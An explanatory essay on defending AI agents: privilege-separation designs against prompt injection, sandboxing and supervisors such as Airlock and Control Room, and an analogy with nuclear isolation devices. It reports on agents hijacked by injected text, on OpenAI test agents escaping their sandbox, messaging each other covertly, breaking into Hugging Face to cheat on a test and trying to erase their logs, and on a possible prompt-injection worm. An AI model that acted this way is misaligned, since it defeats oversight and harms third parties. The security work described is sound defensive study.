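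In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using a privileged model, which takes the manager's request and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes information between them. When the privileged model requests the supplier's e-mail, the controller fetches it, stores it under the name $VAR1, and passes only the name back. The privileged model then requests the engineer's address from $VAR1. The quarantined model extracts an address from the e-mail, and the controller stores it as $VAR2. When the privileged model requests that the schedule be sent to $VAR2, the controller fills in the address.

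The privileged model never receives the e-mail's text, so the instruction about the inbox reaches only a model that cannot send anything. Willison still called his solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use, and because one mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

The design also had a flaw, because the attacker's text could make the quarantined model return the attacker's own address as $VAR2. The system would then follow every step the manager wanted but send the schedule to the attacker.

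Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this hole in 2025 and designed a system called CaMeL to close it. From the manager's request alone, CaMeL's privileged model writes a short program, which in simplified form would be:

```
email = latest_email(sender="pump supplier")
address = quarantined_model("Find the engineer's address", email)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=maintenance_schedule)
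```

A special interpreter runs the program. The e-mail cannot change the control flow, which is the sequence of steps, because the program was complete before anyone opened the e-mail. It can still corrupt the data flow, which is the data passed between steps. The interpreter therefore attaches labels called capabilities to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The address is labelled untrusted because it came from an e-mail. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy, such as a rule that recipients must be on the hospital's list of known contacts. If the attacker has substituted another address, the interpreter can stop and ask the manager.

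But a model that never sees the data cannot react to it. The supplier might write that the engineer is on leave and ask whether next week would do. In *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined agent report to the privileged agent, but only in whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values, and choices from a list the developer fixed in advance. They call this type-directed privilege separation. In the e-mail task, the developer might supply a list of the supplier's twelve engineers. The quarantined agent returns "engineer 7" and "available: false", and the privileged agent proposes another date.

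The instruction to forward the inbox cannot pass through either field. The attacker can at most select the wrong engineer or misreport who is available. The drawback is that the task fails if the e-mail names an engineer who is not on the list.

Willison's 2023 proposal made an exception for answers from a fixed set of categories, and Jacob and colleagues turned this exception into a general method. Their argument that numbers cannot carry an instruction is convincing for one or two numbers, but a long list could in principle encode a sentence, so a cautious developer would also limit how many may pass.

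### What protection costs

The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, and 35 attackers' goals planted in the text that the agent's tools return. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on it with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The undefended agent completed 61.9% of the tasks, and 41.5% of the attacks on it succeeded. With CaMeL no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.9% of the tasks. Part of this drop came from the test setup, because to save compute Hu and colleagues allowed the privileged model 3 attempts at a working program instead of the usual 10. They give CaMeL's originally reported figure as about 35%, which would still be a large drop.

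CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured it with GPT-4o and found that the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output.

The loss of usefulness is smaller with newer models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialists. Putting CaMeL around each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it, and stronger models seem to be better at this.

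Low attack success rates against the strongest models are a poor reason to leave out the boundary. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the planted attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against undefended GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. But Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that these attacks were fixed in advance, and that attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every frontier model in a large test.

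Jacob and colleagues built three agents to test type-directed separation. Their shopping agent turned each product review into two whole numbers, for how relevant it was and how strongly it supported the product, and used the medians so that a single malicious review had little effect. The meeting scheduler passed on only time slots, and the bug fixer passed on only a file number and the line numbers where the bug seemed to be.

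| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, separated | Attacks that succeeded, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% |
| Meeting scheduler | 90% | 91% | 63% |
| Bug fixer | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% |

With separation, no attack succeeded against any of the agents. The first two lost no performance, because the privileged side needs only a few numbers or time slots. A bug report is different because its explanation of what goes wrong is often the most useful part.

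### The OpenClaw experiment

These designs change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change provides the protection. Cheng and Tsao (2026) tried to find out in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*. They ran 22,899 different attacks against a single OpenClaw agent using the model GPT-5 mini. All the attacks had succeeded in an earlier public contest, in which entrants tried to make an e-mail assistant send unauthorised messages. Only 649 (2.83%) succeeded against the OpenClaw agent, and Cheng and Tsao replayed those against three defences.

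The first defence, isolation, used two agents. One read the e-mails and could only store a summary, and the other could send e-mail but saw only that summary. The second defence used a single agent but required it to write its summary in JSON, a format with named fields, in this case the sender, subject, summary and any action items. The third defence combined the first two.

With JSON alone, 92 attacks (14.18%) succeeded, compared with 2 (0.31%) with isolation alone and none with both. The difference was clearest for attacks that tried to extract confidential budget figures, 28.3% of which got past JSON alone and none of which got past isolation. Taking the sending tool away from the agent that reads the e-mails evidently stops far more attacks than formatting its output as JSON.

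The figures do not support everything that Cheng and Tsao conclude. The single agent's failure rate on the 649 attacks is 100% only because they selected attacks that had worked against it. Models answer somewhat randomly, so some of these attacks might have failed on a second try without any defence. The difference between two successes and none could also be due to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that JSON adds anything once the agents are isolated.

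The second agent reads the summaries, and 63.7% of the injections left traces in them. This casts doubt on Cheng and Tsao's claim that the defence holds however convincing an attack is. They acknowledge that an attack designed to survive the summary might do better, but they did not test any. They also did not measure whether the divided agent was still useful. The assistant's task was to summarise e-mails, so an agent that never sent anything would have had a perfect security score.

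### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately is not enough when agents pass work to one another. Suppose a coordinating agent has a mail agent under it, and CaMeL protects both. The coordinator obtains a summary of the supplier's e-mail and passes it to the mail agent with the instruction "Send this summary to the engineer". The coordinator's interpreter has labelled the summary as untrusted, but the mail agent treats the coordinator as its user and everything it sends as trusted, so the attacker's text reaches the mail agent's privileged model.

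Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and demonstrate it with three CaMeL agents. An instruction hidden in a database passed through two of them harmlessly. The third sent a summary of job applicants to the right colleague and also to an outsider. They show that any such hierarchy that handles untrusted data is vulnerable as long as agents can put tool results into instructions for other agents. The fault lies in the connection between the agents, each of which works as specified.

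The proposed remedy gives every message between agents two channels, one for instructions and one for sealed data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL around each agent, and 0% with the two channels. All the attacks that succeeded with CaMeL around each agent were boundary laundering. None of these tests used CaMeL's policies about who may receive what, so they measured only the protection of the control flow.

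### Permitted actions with an attacker's content

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to summarise the supplier's e-mail and send the summary to the nurses. The attacker wrote that e-mail, and the summary includes the attacker's claim that the nurses can ignore a certain pump alarm. None of the three designs prevents this, because the nurses are trusted recipients, the assistant follows its plan exactly, and every step is permitted.

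A harmless version occurred in an AgentDojo test. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes an agent that, like CaMeL, tracks what may be done with each piece of data. A user asked it to book one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the first hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in full, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack. The paper argues that the user was allowed to see the reviews, so the benchmark is at fault for only searching for the attacker's words. Jacob and colleagues likewise say that misinformation is arguably a different problem from prompt injection, though they concede it can do harm. Their example is an agent that trades shares based on social media sentiment, which an attacker can mislead by posting complaints about a company.

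This seems fair for hotel reviews. For the pump alarm, whether the attack counts as injection or misinformation makes no difference to the patient.

The designs also assume that the privileged model is trying to do what the user asked. But the hospital's server agent might look for a way around a refusal even when there is no attacker. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) allows for this by treating the whole agent as potentially hostile. Only a separate executor can use tools that affect the outside world. The agent proposes an action, a policy engine approves or rejects the complete request, and the executor carries it out only if the recipient, the content and the other details still match the approval. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, this cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.64% and the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.1% to 60.8%.

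SecureClaw is the closest of these designs to OpenSSH's monitor, but its task is harder. Whether a user has logged in has a definite answer, but whether an engineer should receive a particular schedule depends on what the manager intended. Ma and Schmid do not claim that every action the policy allows is the one the user wanted. If the policy lets any supplier contact receive any maintenance schedule, the executor can send the right schedule to the wrong contact.

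CaMeL's designers also accept that they have not fully solved prompt injection. By Willison's account, they concede that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who must approve many actions get tired and start approving everything. Stricter policies prevent more mistakes but interrupt the user more often, which makes each approval a less reliable check.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

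Some requests cannot be planned in advance. If the manager says "Do whatever the supplier's e-mail asks", the privileged model cannot write a useful program without the e-mail's contents. It can prepare branches, such as one that sends the schedule and another that sends the invoice, depending on which the supplier wants. The e-mail can then select a branch but cannot add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this selection branch steering and do not count it as a breach. That is reasonable when every branch is harmless. But if the hospital's server agent has one branch that restarts a database and another that restores it from last week's backup, an attacker may be able to erase a week of medication records by selecting the second.

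Bug fixing is an everyday case for privilege separation because strangers write the bug reports. Hu and colleagues tested a strict version on 232 reports. The model that could edit the code received nothing from the model that read the report, and it fixed none of the bugs.

The Twin Agent design relaxes the split between the exploring agent and the privileged agent. The exploring agent reads the report, follows what the privileged agent is doing, and can send it free-text hints of at most 100 characters. A language model screens each hint for signs of an attack. With GPT-5.2, Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, slightly more than the 61.2% fixed by an undefended agent, but it cost about twice as much. The planted attacks succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended agent and never against Twin Agent.

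Hu and colleagues then attacked their own design with hints that a program had refined over 100 rounds. They could always make the exploring agent pass such a hint on. At least one hint got past the detector in 57 of the 232 cases, and in 11 (4.7%) the privileged agent carried out the harmful action. When they reran those 11 cases five times each, none succeeded again, so luck played a large part. However, an attacker who can submit many bug reports can keep trying until one succeeds.

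The e-mail can't affect CaMeL's control flow because it never reaches the privileged model. But Twin Agent's privileged model reads an attacker's words, so it is safe only as long as 100 characters are too few to mislead it. Hu and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee. They rely on evidence that attacks on the latest models have tended to need long texts, but a new attack or model could change that.

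## Sandboxes for AI agents, and where to put the supervisor

An agent that writes and runs its own programs can do harm without requesting a forbidden tool. A script that the hospital's agent runs to search the error reports could also open a password file or contact an outside server. Some makers try to prevent this with a list of commands considered safe to run, but such lists are easy to get wrong. Willison (2026) describes an agent from the data company Snowflake that could run a file-reading command without human approval. An attacker planted text in a code repository that got the agent to hide a harmful command inside the permitted one. Snowflake has since fixed this. Willison does not trust such lists at all and prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process can do.

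A sandbox limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact, so nobody has to judge whether the code itself is safe. The method is older than AI agents. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) gives games from unknown developers and suspected malware as typical things to run in a sandbox.

### What a sandbox restricts

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats three restrictions as mandatory for agents that write code. The sandbox should block connections to arbitrary sites, so that the code can't send data out or give an outsider remote control. It should block writing outside the agent's working folder. It should also block changes to configuration files wherever they are, because programs outside the sandbox often read these files and run the commands they contain.

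The last rule is awkward for the hospital's agent, whose job includes editing configuration files. The agent would have to send each proposed edit to the supervisor, which would check it and write the file.

The restrictions must also cover every program that the agent's code starts, or the agent could get around them by starting another program. Most sandboxes also limit memory and processor time.

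Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, need different treatment, because the agent often has to use them. Willison describes a hosted sandbox from the software company Deno that gives the code a meaningless placeholder instead of the real key. A proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real key only in requests to an approved server, so a stolen placeholder is useless to an attacker.

A sandbox controls what an agent can reach, but the agent can still misuse the approved server, so its actions there need a separate control. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, gives the example of a gym-booking agent whose makers had limited which booking service it could call, but not whose reservations it could act on.

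Developers keep giving agents more access because it makes them more useful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but each new permission increases the damage a failure could do.

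### What enforces the restrictions

Some restrictions work only if the program cooperates. For example, a program can ignore a setting that tells it to send its traffic through a proxy. A language runtime, the operating system's kernel, a hypervisor or the processor can enforce restrictions even on programs that don't cooperate.

| Enforced by | Examples | Trusted base | What the agent still shares |
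|---|---|---|---|
| Language runtime | WebAssembly | the runtime, the kernel beneath it, the processor | often a process, always the kernel |
| Operating-system kernel | containers, Landlock, Seatbelt | the whole kernel, the processor | the kernel |
| Hypervisor | virtual machines | the hypervisor, its simulated devices, usually the host's operating system, the processor | the physical machine |
| Processor hardware | Arm CCA, AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX | the processor and its firmware | caches, processor time |

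A program in the WebAssembly format can call only the outside functions provided by its language runtime, the software that executes it. Willison has used WebAssembly to run Python code written by an agent, and reported that GPT-5.5 had so far failed to break out. One model's failure is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. Ordinary programs also must be converted before they can run this way.

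Kernel restrictions work with ordinary programs. A container is a group of processes that the kernel limits to certain files and network connections. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, so one exploitable flaw in the kernel can break the isolation of all of them. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes that "containers don't contain".

A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one computer, each with its own kernel. NVIDIA recommends this arrangement because an agent that takes over the kernel inside its virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor. But the hypervisor also simulates a disk, a network card and perhaps a screen, and the software that simulates them has to process whatever the agent sends it. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a test that the security firm Trail of Bits published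 in August 2026. GPT-5.6-Cyber broke out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine often enough to remove the tester's doubts, and running the machine with a display gave the model more to attack. Other researchers have built benchmarks that count how often models escape from standard sandboxes, though a low count is evidence only about the weaknesses those benchmarks include.

Makers use different methods for different products. According to Willison, Anthropic's chat product uses gVisor, a layer between programs and the kernel. Its coding agent relies on kernel restrictions when it runs on a user's computer, and its office agent, Claude Cowork, runs in a full virtual machine.

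The last row of the table describes confidential virtual machines. Chip makers developed them for cloud customers who did not want to trust the cloud company, so the processor stops the host's operating system and hypervisor from reading a confidential machine's memory. However, the host still controls when each machine runs. A hijacked host could not change the deceleration stored by a braking checker in a confidential virtual machine, but it could stop running the checker.

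### Where the supervisor runs

A sandbox that blocked all outside access would be useless for most work, so a supervisor has to control which files and connections the agent can use. That makes the supervisor the obvious target for an attack.

A supervisor can fail even when nobody has taken control of it. Willison reports an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that gets Claude Code to start malware in auto mode, where a model approves or rejects the agent's commands. Rehberger says the attack works 80% of the time. In a few runs, the agent detected the malware and issued a command to stop it, but auto mode rejected that command. Rehberger recommends a sandbox for agents that run unattended, and Willison agrees.

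Many supervisors run as ordinary software on the host computer, outside the agent's container or virtual machine. An agent that escapes to the host can rewrite the supervisor's rules and delete its logs. Putting the agent and supervisor in one confidential virtual machine protects both from a hijacked host, but leaves the supervisor exposed to the agent.

In Willison's own recent design, the agent program stays outside the sandbox and sends in only the code to be run. This protects the agent's passwords from that code, but it helps less if the owner is worried about the agent program itself.

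### Airlock

Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, give the agent and the supervisor a confidential virtual machine each. Their system, published by researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, works as follows:

1. The user lists the servers the agent may contact and the files it may read or change, and supplies any passwords. All of this stays in the supervisor's machine.
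2. Each machine gives the processor's firmware a policy that identifies the other by a fingerprint of its starting software. If the policies agree and the fingerprints match, the firmware sets up a region of memory that only these two machines can use. It also removes any memory that the agent's machine shares with the host, and accepts no later changes to the policies.
3. The agent runs as usual, but its machine has only two devices for outside contact, a file system and a socket (a channel for exchanging data). The supervisor's machine serves both.
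4. When the agent requests a connection, the supervisor checks the destination and the type of request. If the rules allow it, the supervisor makes the connection through its own network card and relays the data. The agent holds fake passwords, which the supervisor replaces with real ones in approved requests.
5. When the agent opens a file, the supervisor's machine checks the request and then reads or writes the disk itself.
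6. The supervisor's machine logs file accesses and connections, and sends the log to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until the ledger holds its record.

When one virtual machine sends a message to another, the host normally passes on the notification. In Airlock, the firmware delivers it directly, which cuts the median round trip from 38.5 microseconds to 9.9.

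Moving large amounts of data was slower, with socket throughput 51 to 70% lower than between two programs in the same virtual machine. Most file operations took at most 14% longer, but a small write that had to reach the disk immediately took 2.5 times as long.

Agents spend much of their time waiting for a model, so users would notice a smaller slowdown than the measured drop in throughput. Across 12 tasks, the average time rose from 85.7 seconds to 91.4, or to 95.0 with the outside ledger on. Most of the time the ledger added came from connections, each of which waited about a quarter of a second for its record.

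Abdollahi and colleagues could not buy a processor with the Arm features that Airlock needs, so they timed it on a small board that imitates those features in software. The results are therefore approximate. They measure only speed, and the case for Airlock's security is an argument from its design.

If that argument is right, an agent that has taken over its whole machine, including the kernel, still cannot open a forbidden file, contact a forbidden server, read the real passwords or alter the log. Even if it also took over the supervisor's machine, the outside ledger would preserve everything up to the last few seconds.

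The trusted base is larger than the phrase "hardware-isolated" may suggest. It includes the processor, the firmware, and everything in the supervisor's machine, including its own complete Linux kernel. This is much larger than the minimal kernel that Rushby favoured for aircraft. However, the agent can send data to that machine only through the two devices, and the host's operating system and hypervisor no longer have to be trustworthy.

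Airlock's stated exclusions are physical attacks, flaws in the processor or firmware, denial of service, wrong answers from the agent, and misuse of remote services that the rules allow. Airlock also leaves some covert channels, which are hidden ways to pass information, such as varying the timing of requests. The exclusion of misused remote services is probably the most serious for a security engineer, because OpenAI's agents had got out that way four months earlier.

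### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models ran as agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could contact an internal package server that supplied the software they needed.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident begins in May, when agents in training started using the package server to leave messages for each other. They could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same password for the server. Later that month, some of them used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed both the messages and some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

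By early July agents had taken administrator control of the server, and their traffic made it crash. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the vulnerable functions, withdrew the shared password from new work and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. Testing resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents got out to the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw in the package server.

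The agents were trying to cheat on their test. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems. They ran code on 41 of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until 20 July.

The sandbox around the agents failed too. On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. When the second tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so the agent went through the package server.

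A boundary drawn around only the sandbox and the network controls would have left out the critical component, the package server. The agents could reach that server, and it could reach the internet, so the separation was only as good as the server's software. The server was therefore part of the trusted base, whether or not anybody had listed it there. GitLab's *サンドボックスの閉鎖性は、AIエージェントが到達できる範囲で決まる*, a Japanese-language post by the software company, states the general rule that each destination on a sandbox's permitted list adds whatever it can reach to the sandbox's reach. GitLab advises treating any internal service that untrusted code can contact as though it were exposed to the internet, and limiting that service's outgoing connections.

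The same mistake can happen inside a web page. Willison describes a flaw in ChatGPT, which displays small programs written by the model in a sandboxed part of the page. A math keyboard elsewhere on the page accepted messages from the sandbox and could be made to act on them. A malicious shared link could therefore give an attacker access to another user's private data.

Airlock would have helped with part of the July incident. The agents would have gained little by taking control of their own virtual machines, and the outside ledger would have kept a record they couldn't alter. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or falsify their logs. But if the rules had allowed contact with the package server, the supervisor would have relayed the agents' requests to it. Airlock can restrict requests by type, but OpenAI had already tried that kind of restriction on 5 and 6 July.

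James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), says that as recently as 2025 some people told researchers working on stronger sandboxes that they were guarding against a "sci-fi eventuality".

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first responded by denying all outgoing network access to research workloads, removing the package server from that environment, and requiring a small virtual machine around every sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets a more general requirement that compromising one workload or supporting service should not be enough to open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. The company was also removing shared services that might be vulnerable.

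By November OpenAI had decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes inside virtual machines, which are in turn inside network barriers that cut off the entire cluster. Teams of the company's strongest models continually try to get out, or to communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The company also writes that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models".

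The main addition is monitoring. Software that inspects a model's internal activity passes suspicious cases to other models, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions and can alert staff. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the July records through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying this incident. A replay also cannot show whether staff would have acted on the alert, and in June they had an alert but let the test continue.

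A better test came in September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. Monitoring worked this time. The monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. But containment had failed again, even after two months of work to strengthen it.

### Control Room

Monitoring is useful only if someone or something can stop the agent. Airlock's supervisor stops it by blocking individual actions. Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November 2026, cuts off the model's output instead.

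*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a procedure for stopping research jobs, such as training runs or tests. Each job must first obtain an identification number from Control Room, and a job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the engine rejects all further requests from that job.

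OpenAI put the check in the inference layer rather than the research code. Many teams write the research code and change it often, so a revision might remove a safety check placed there. The inference layer has fewer and more uniform routes through it, so it is easier to ensure that every request goes through the check. The same reasoning led the 1972 security panel to a single mechanism that no program could bypass.

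A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the engines handle so many requests that they briefly store recent permissions instead of asking again, and an old permission may outlast the stop order. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. As CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, the 35 seconds start only when the order arrives. In the September incident, they would have added little to the 18 minutes that passed before a person began looking at the alert. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system or said how often it has used it.

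Cutting off the model does not undo what the agent has done, and the rest of the job can keep running. For example, a script the agent had started to delete old files would keep deleting them. The agent may also find another model. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a report in Russian, says that the model that got out in September contacted an outside chatbot, and Control Room has no control over other companies' models. OpenAI also keeps checking whether any of its own models are running outside the system.

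If Control Room breaks down, the engines reject every request until it is back. This rule applied first to frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. It is a sensible default for experiments, which can wait, but it would be dangerous on a warehouse vehicle whose braking checker contained a vision network, because a lost connection would disable the checker. The vehicle's designers would have to make the brakes come on whenever the vision network's output stopped.

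Airlock and Control Room could work together, since they fail in different ways. If an agent escapes its virtual machine through a flaw in Airlock's file service, Control Room can still switch off the model the agent depends on. Control Room can't stop damage that an agent does in the first ten seconds, but Airlock checks each request before carrying it out.

### Poor configuration or a deeper limit

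Many security engineers attribute the July incident more to OpenAI's security than to AI. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls it a classic failure of separation, because OpenAI isolated the agents but let all of them reach one shared component with network access. Eric Brandwine of Amazon says in SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* that the incident is mostly about infrastructure, and that boundaries have to be outside the agent's reasoning. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that a freely available model from 2025 could have done the same with the right tools, and that people are surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes.

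TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* makes the strongest claim, that a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different outcome. Its author runs Coder, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but the facts largely support him. The agents shared a password, the package server had far more internet access than it needed, and staff did not act on early warnings. Later in July, agents also used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw that OpenAI had not yet patched.

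According to Willison, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs after the Hugging Face incident and found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations. The prompt in these tests told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner, Claude did have internet access, so it did not have to escape from anything.

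Good configuration would have made the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package server less useful to the agents, though it would not have removed them. If the server had been able to contact only a few package registries, the agents could not have used it to reach the whole internet.

Sandboxes may not be enough even when companies configure them properly. The September error happened at a company that had just spent weeks checking its research systems for such errors. Configurations change constantly, and OpenAI warns in its technical report that agents can find a single mistake in an otherwise sound system. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Horatau is closer to this position than his title suggests, because he says designers should expect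 any sandbox to fail eventually and limit the damage in advance.

It is also hard to tell a good configuration from a bad one. The TechRadar article recommends a scale, published in March 2026, that rates a sandbox in seven layers, including files, network, credentials and logging. Each layer gets a score from 0 for no enforcement to 4 for a structural barrier, with 3 for irreversible restrictions enforced by the kernel. The scale would reveal a sandbox that relies on a program's cooperation. It might not reveal a weakness in a service outside the sandbox, such as a package server, and a sandbox that let agents contact only that server could still have earned a good score for its network layer.

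In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) raises a different problem. He harshly criticizes OpenAI's handling of the incident, including the late May warning and the unpatched kernel, but in a passage that Willison reproduces, he focuses on the messages on the package server. Although the agents were in separate sandboxes, they left each other instructions in a place they could all reach, and those instructions changed what the recipients did.

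Green argues that personal assistants could spread a computer worm through e-mail, shared documents or chat. The worm would consist of a text that hijacks an agent (prompt injection) and an agent that carries the text to the next one. He adds that OpenAI has published evidence that models will pass on such self-copying instructions, although nobody has yet seen a case outside a laboratory.

A worm of this kind could spread without a flaw in any sandbox. Even if the hospital's e-mail assistant and the pump supplier's each ran under Airlock with every component working as designed, both supervisors would deliver the infected message, because the two organisations are supposed to exchange e-mail.

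## Isolation devices and the maximum credible fault

A nuclear reactor's protection system measures pressures, temperatures and water levels, and shuts the reactor down if they leave safe limits. Operators want the same readings on ordinary control-room displays, so the safety circuits have to send signals to equipment built to a lower standard. The wire carrying those signals can also carry a fault back to the safety circuits. If a power cable touches the display end, for example, its voltage may destroy the electronics that should shut down the reactor.

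An isolation device, or isolator, goes into the wire to prevent this. It passes the signal outwards and should stop faults on the display side from degrading the safety circuit. Isolators became much more common after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made every plant install a safety parameter display system, which shows the most important readings in one place. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Selected Fault Testing of Electronic Isolation Devices Used in Nuclear Power Plant* (1994), most of these displays were not safety equipment themselves, so connecting them to safety circuits required many new isolators.

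### How an isolator passes a signal but not a fault

Many isolators contain a transformer, a pair of coils close together but not connected. A changing current in one coil produces a voltage in the other through a magnetic field. A steady current produces no voltage, and a pressure reading may stay steady for hours. The isolator therefore uses the reading to vary a rapid oscillation, sends it across the transformer, and recovers the reading on the other side.

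An optical coupler turns the signal into light, sends the light across a gap that does not conduct electricity, and turns it back into a voltage. The gap may be inside a single chip, or it may be a glass fibre hundreds of feet long.

In a relay, the safety signal powers a coil whose magnetic field moves a switch in a separate circuit. A relay can transmit only on or off, but it is simple and robust. Boiling-water reactors rely heavily on relays, while many pressurised-water reactors use electronic isolators.

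Fuses and circuit breakers leave the two sides connected until too much current flows, then break the circuit. They take a moment to act and don't stop faults too small to trip them. IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2015), the international standard on isolation devices (IEC 62808), covers them as a way to isolate power circuits.

The isolator needs power, which it usually gets from the non-safety side. A fault can also enter through this connection, so transformer-coupled isolators have another transformer in the power supply.

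### What the rules require

The main US rule is clause 5.6 of IEEE 603, an Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers standard that federal regulations make binding. As the NRC's *Guidance on Application and Qualification of Isolation Devices* (2016) quotes it, "no credible failure on the nonsafety side" of an isolation device may prevent any part of a safety system from meeting its minimum performance requirements. The rule applies during and after any event in which the plant needs that safety function. Some older plants may follow a similar clause in an earlier standard.

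The word "credible" limits the rule considerably. An isolator does not have to withstand everything, only the failures that somebody has judged possible.

IEEE 384, a companion standard, defines the maximum credible fault as the largest voltage or current disturbance that may exist in a circuit, given where the circuit runs, what it connects to, and which failures it may credibly experience. The standard also covers physical separation, such as the distance between cables. According to the introduction to the current edition (IEEE, 2018), a 1992 revision shortened some of the distances after the industry had tested what electrical faults do to neighbouring cables. A 2008 revision recognised that optical fibre inherently isolates circuits.

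IEC 62808 gives guidance on working out the maximum credible fault and using it to set test levels. The NRC's guidance, known to reviewers as BTP 7-11, describes what a plant owner should show:

1. Engineers look for every source of electricity that could reach the isolator's non-safety terminals through a damaged cable, a failed component or a technician's mistake. The worst voltage and current they find become the maximum credible fault for that plant.
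2. They decide how much disturbance the safety circuit can tolerate, so that the test has a definite pass mark.
3. They apply the fault between the two output wires, and then between the wires and the ground. They also short-circuit, ground and disconnect the outputs, and apply brief surges, including to the power terminals.
4. They monitor the terminals on the safety side throughout, and keep the fault on long enough for the readings to settle.

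A test needs to apply the fault both between the two wires and between the wires and the ground. If both wires rise by 100 volts together, an instrument that reads the difference between them will show no change, but the insulation between the wires and the ground still has to withstand the 100 volts.

The fault is allowed to destroy the isolator, as long as the safety side is unharmed. The NRC wants the isolator's parts arranged so that shattered pieces, molten solder, fire and smoke cannot cross the barrier.

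### A calculation for the Hatch plant

*Supplement to Submittal of SPDS Information* (Gucwa, 1984) gives Georgia Power's case for the isolators used with the new display at its Hatch plant. The company took 50 volts as the maximum credible fault because the display's cables ran in trays where no wire carried more than that. NRC staff then asked about the electrical cabinets the cables passed through, which had 120-volt supplies. Gucwa replied that the power cables were placed where they were unlikely to touch the instrument cables.

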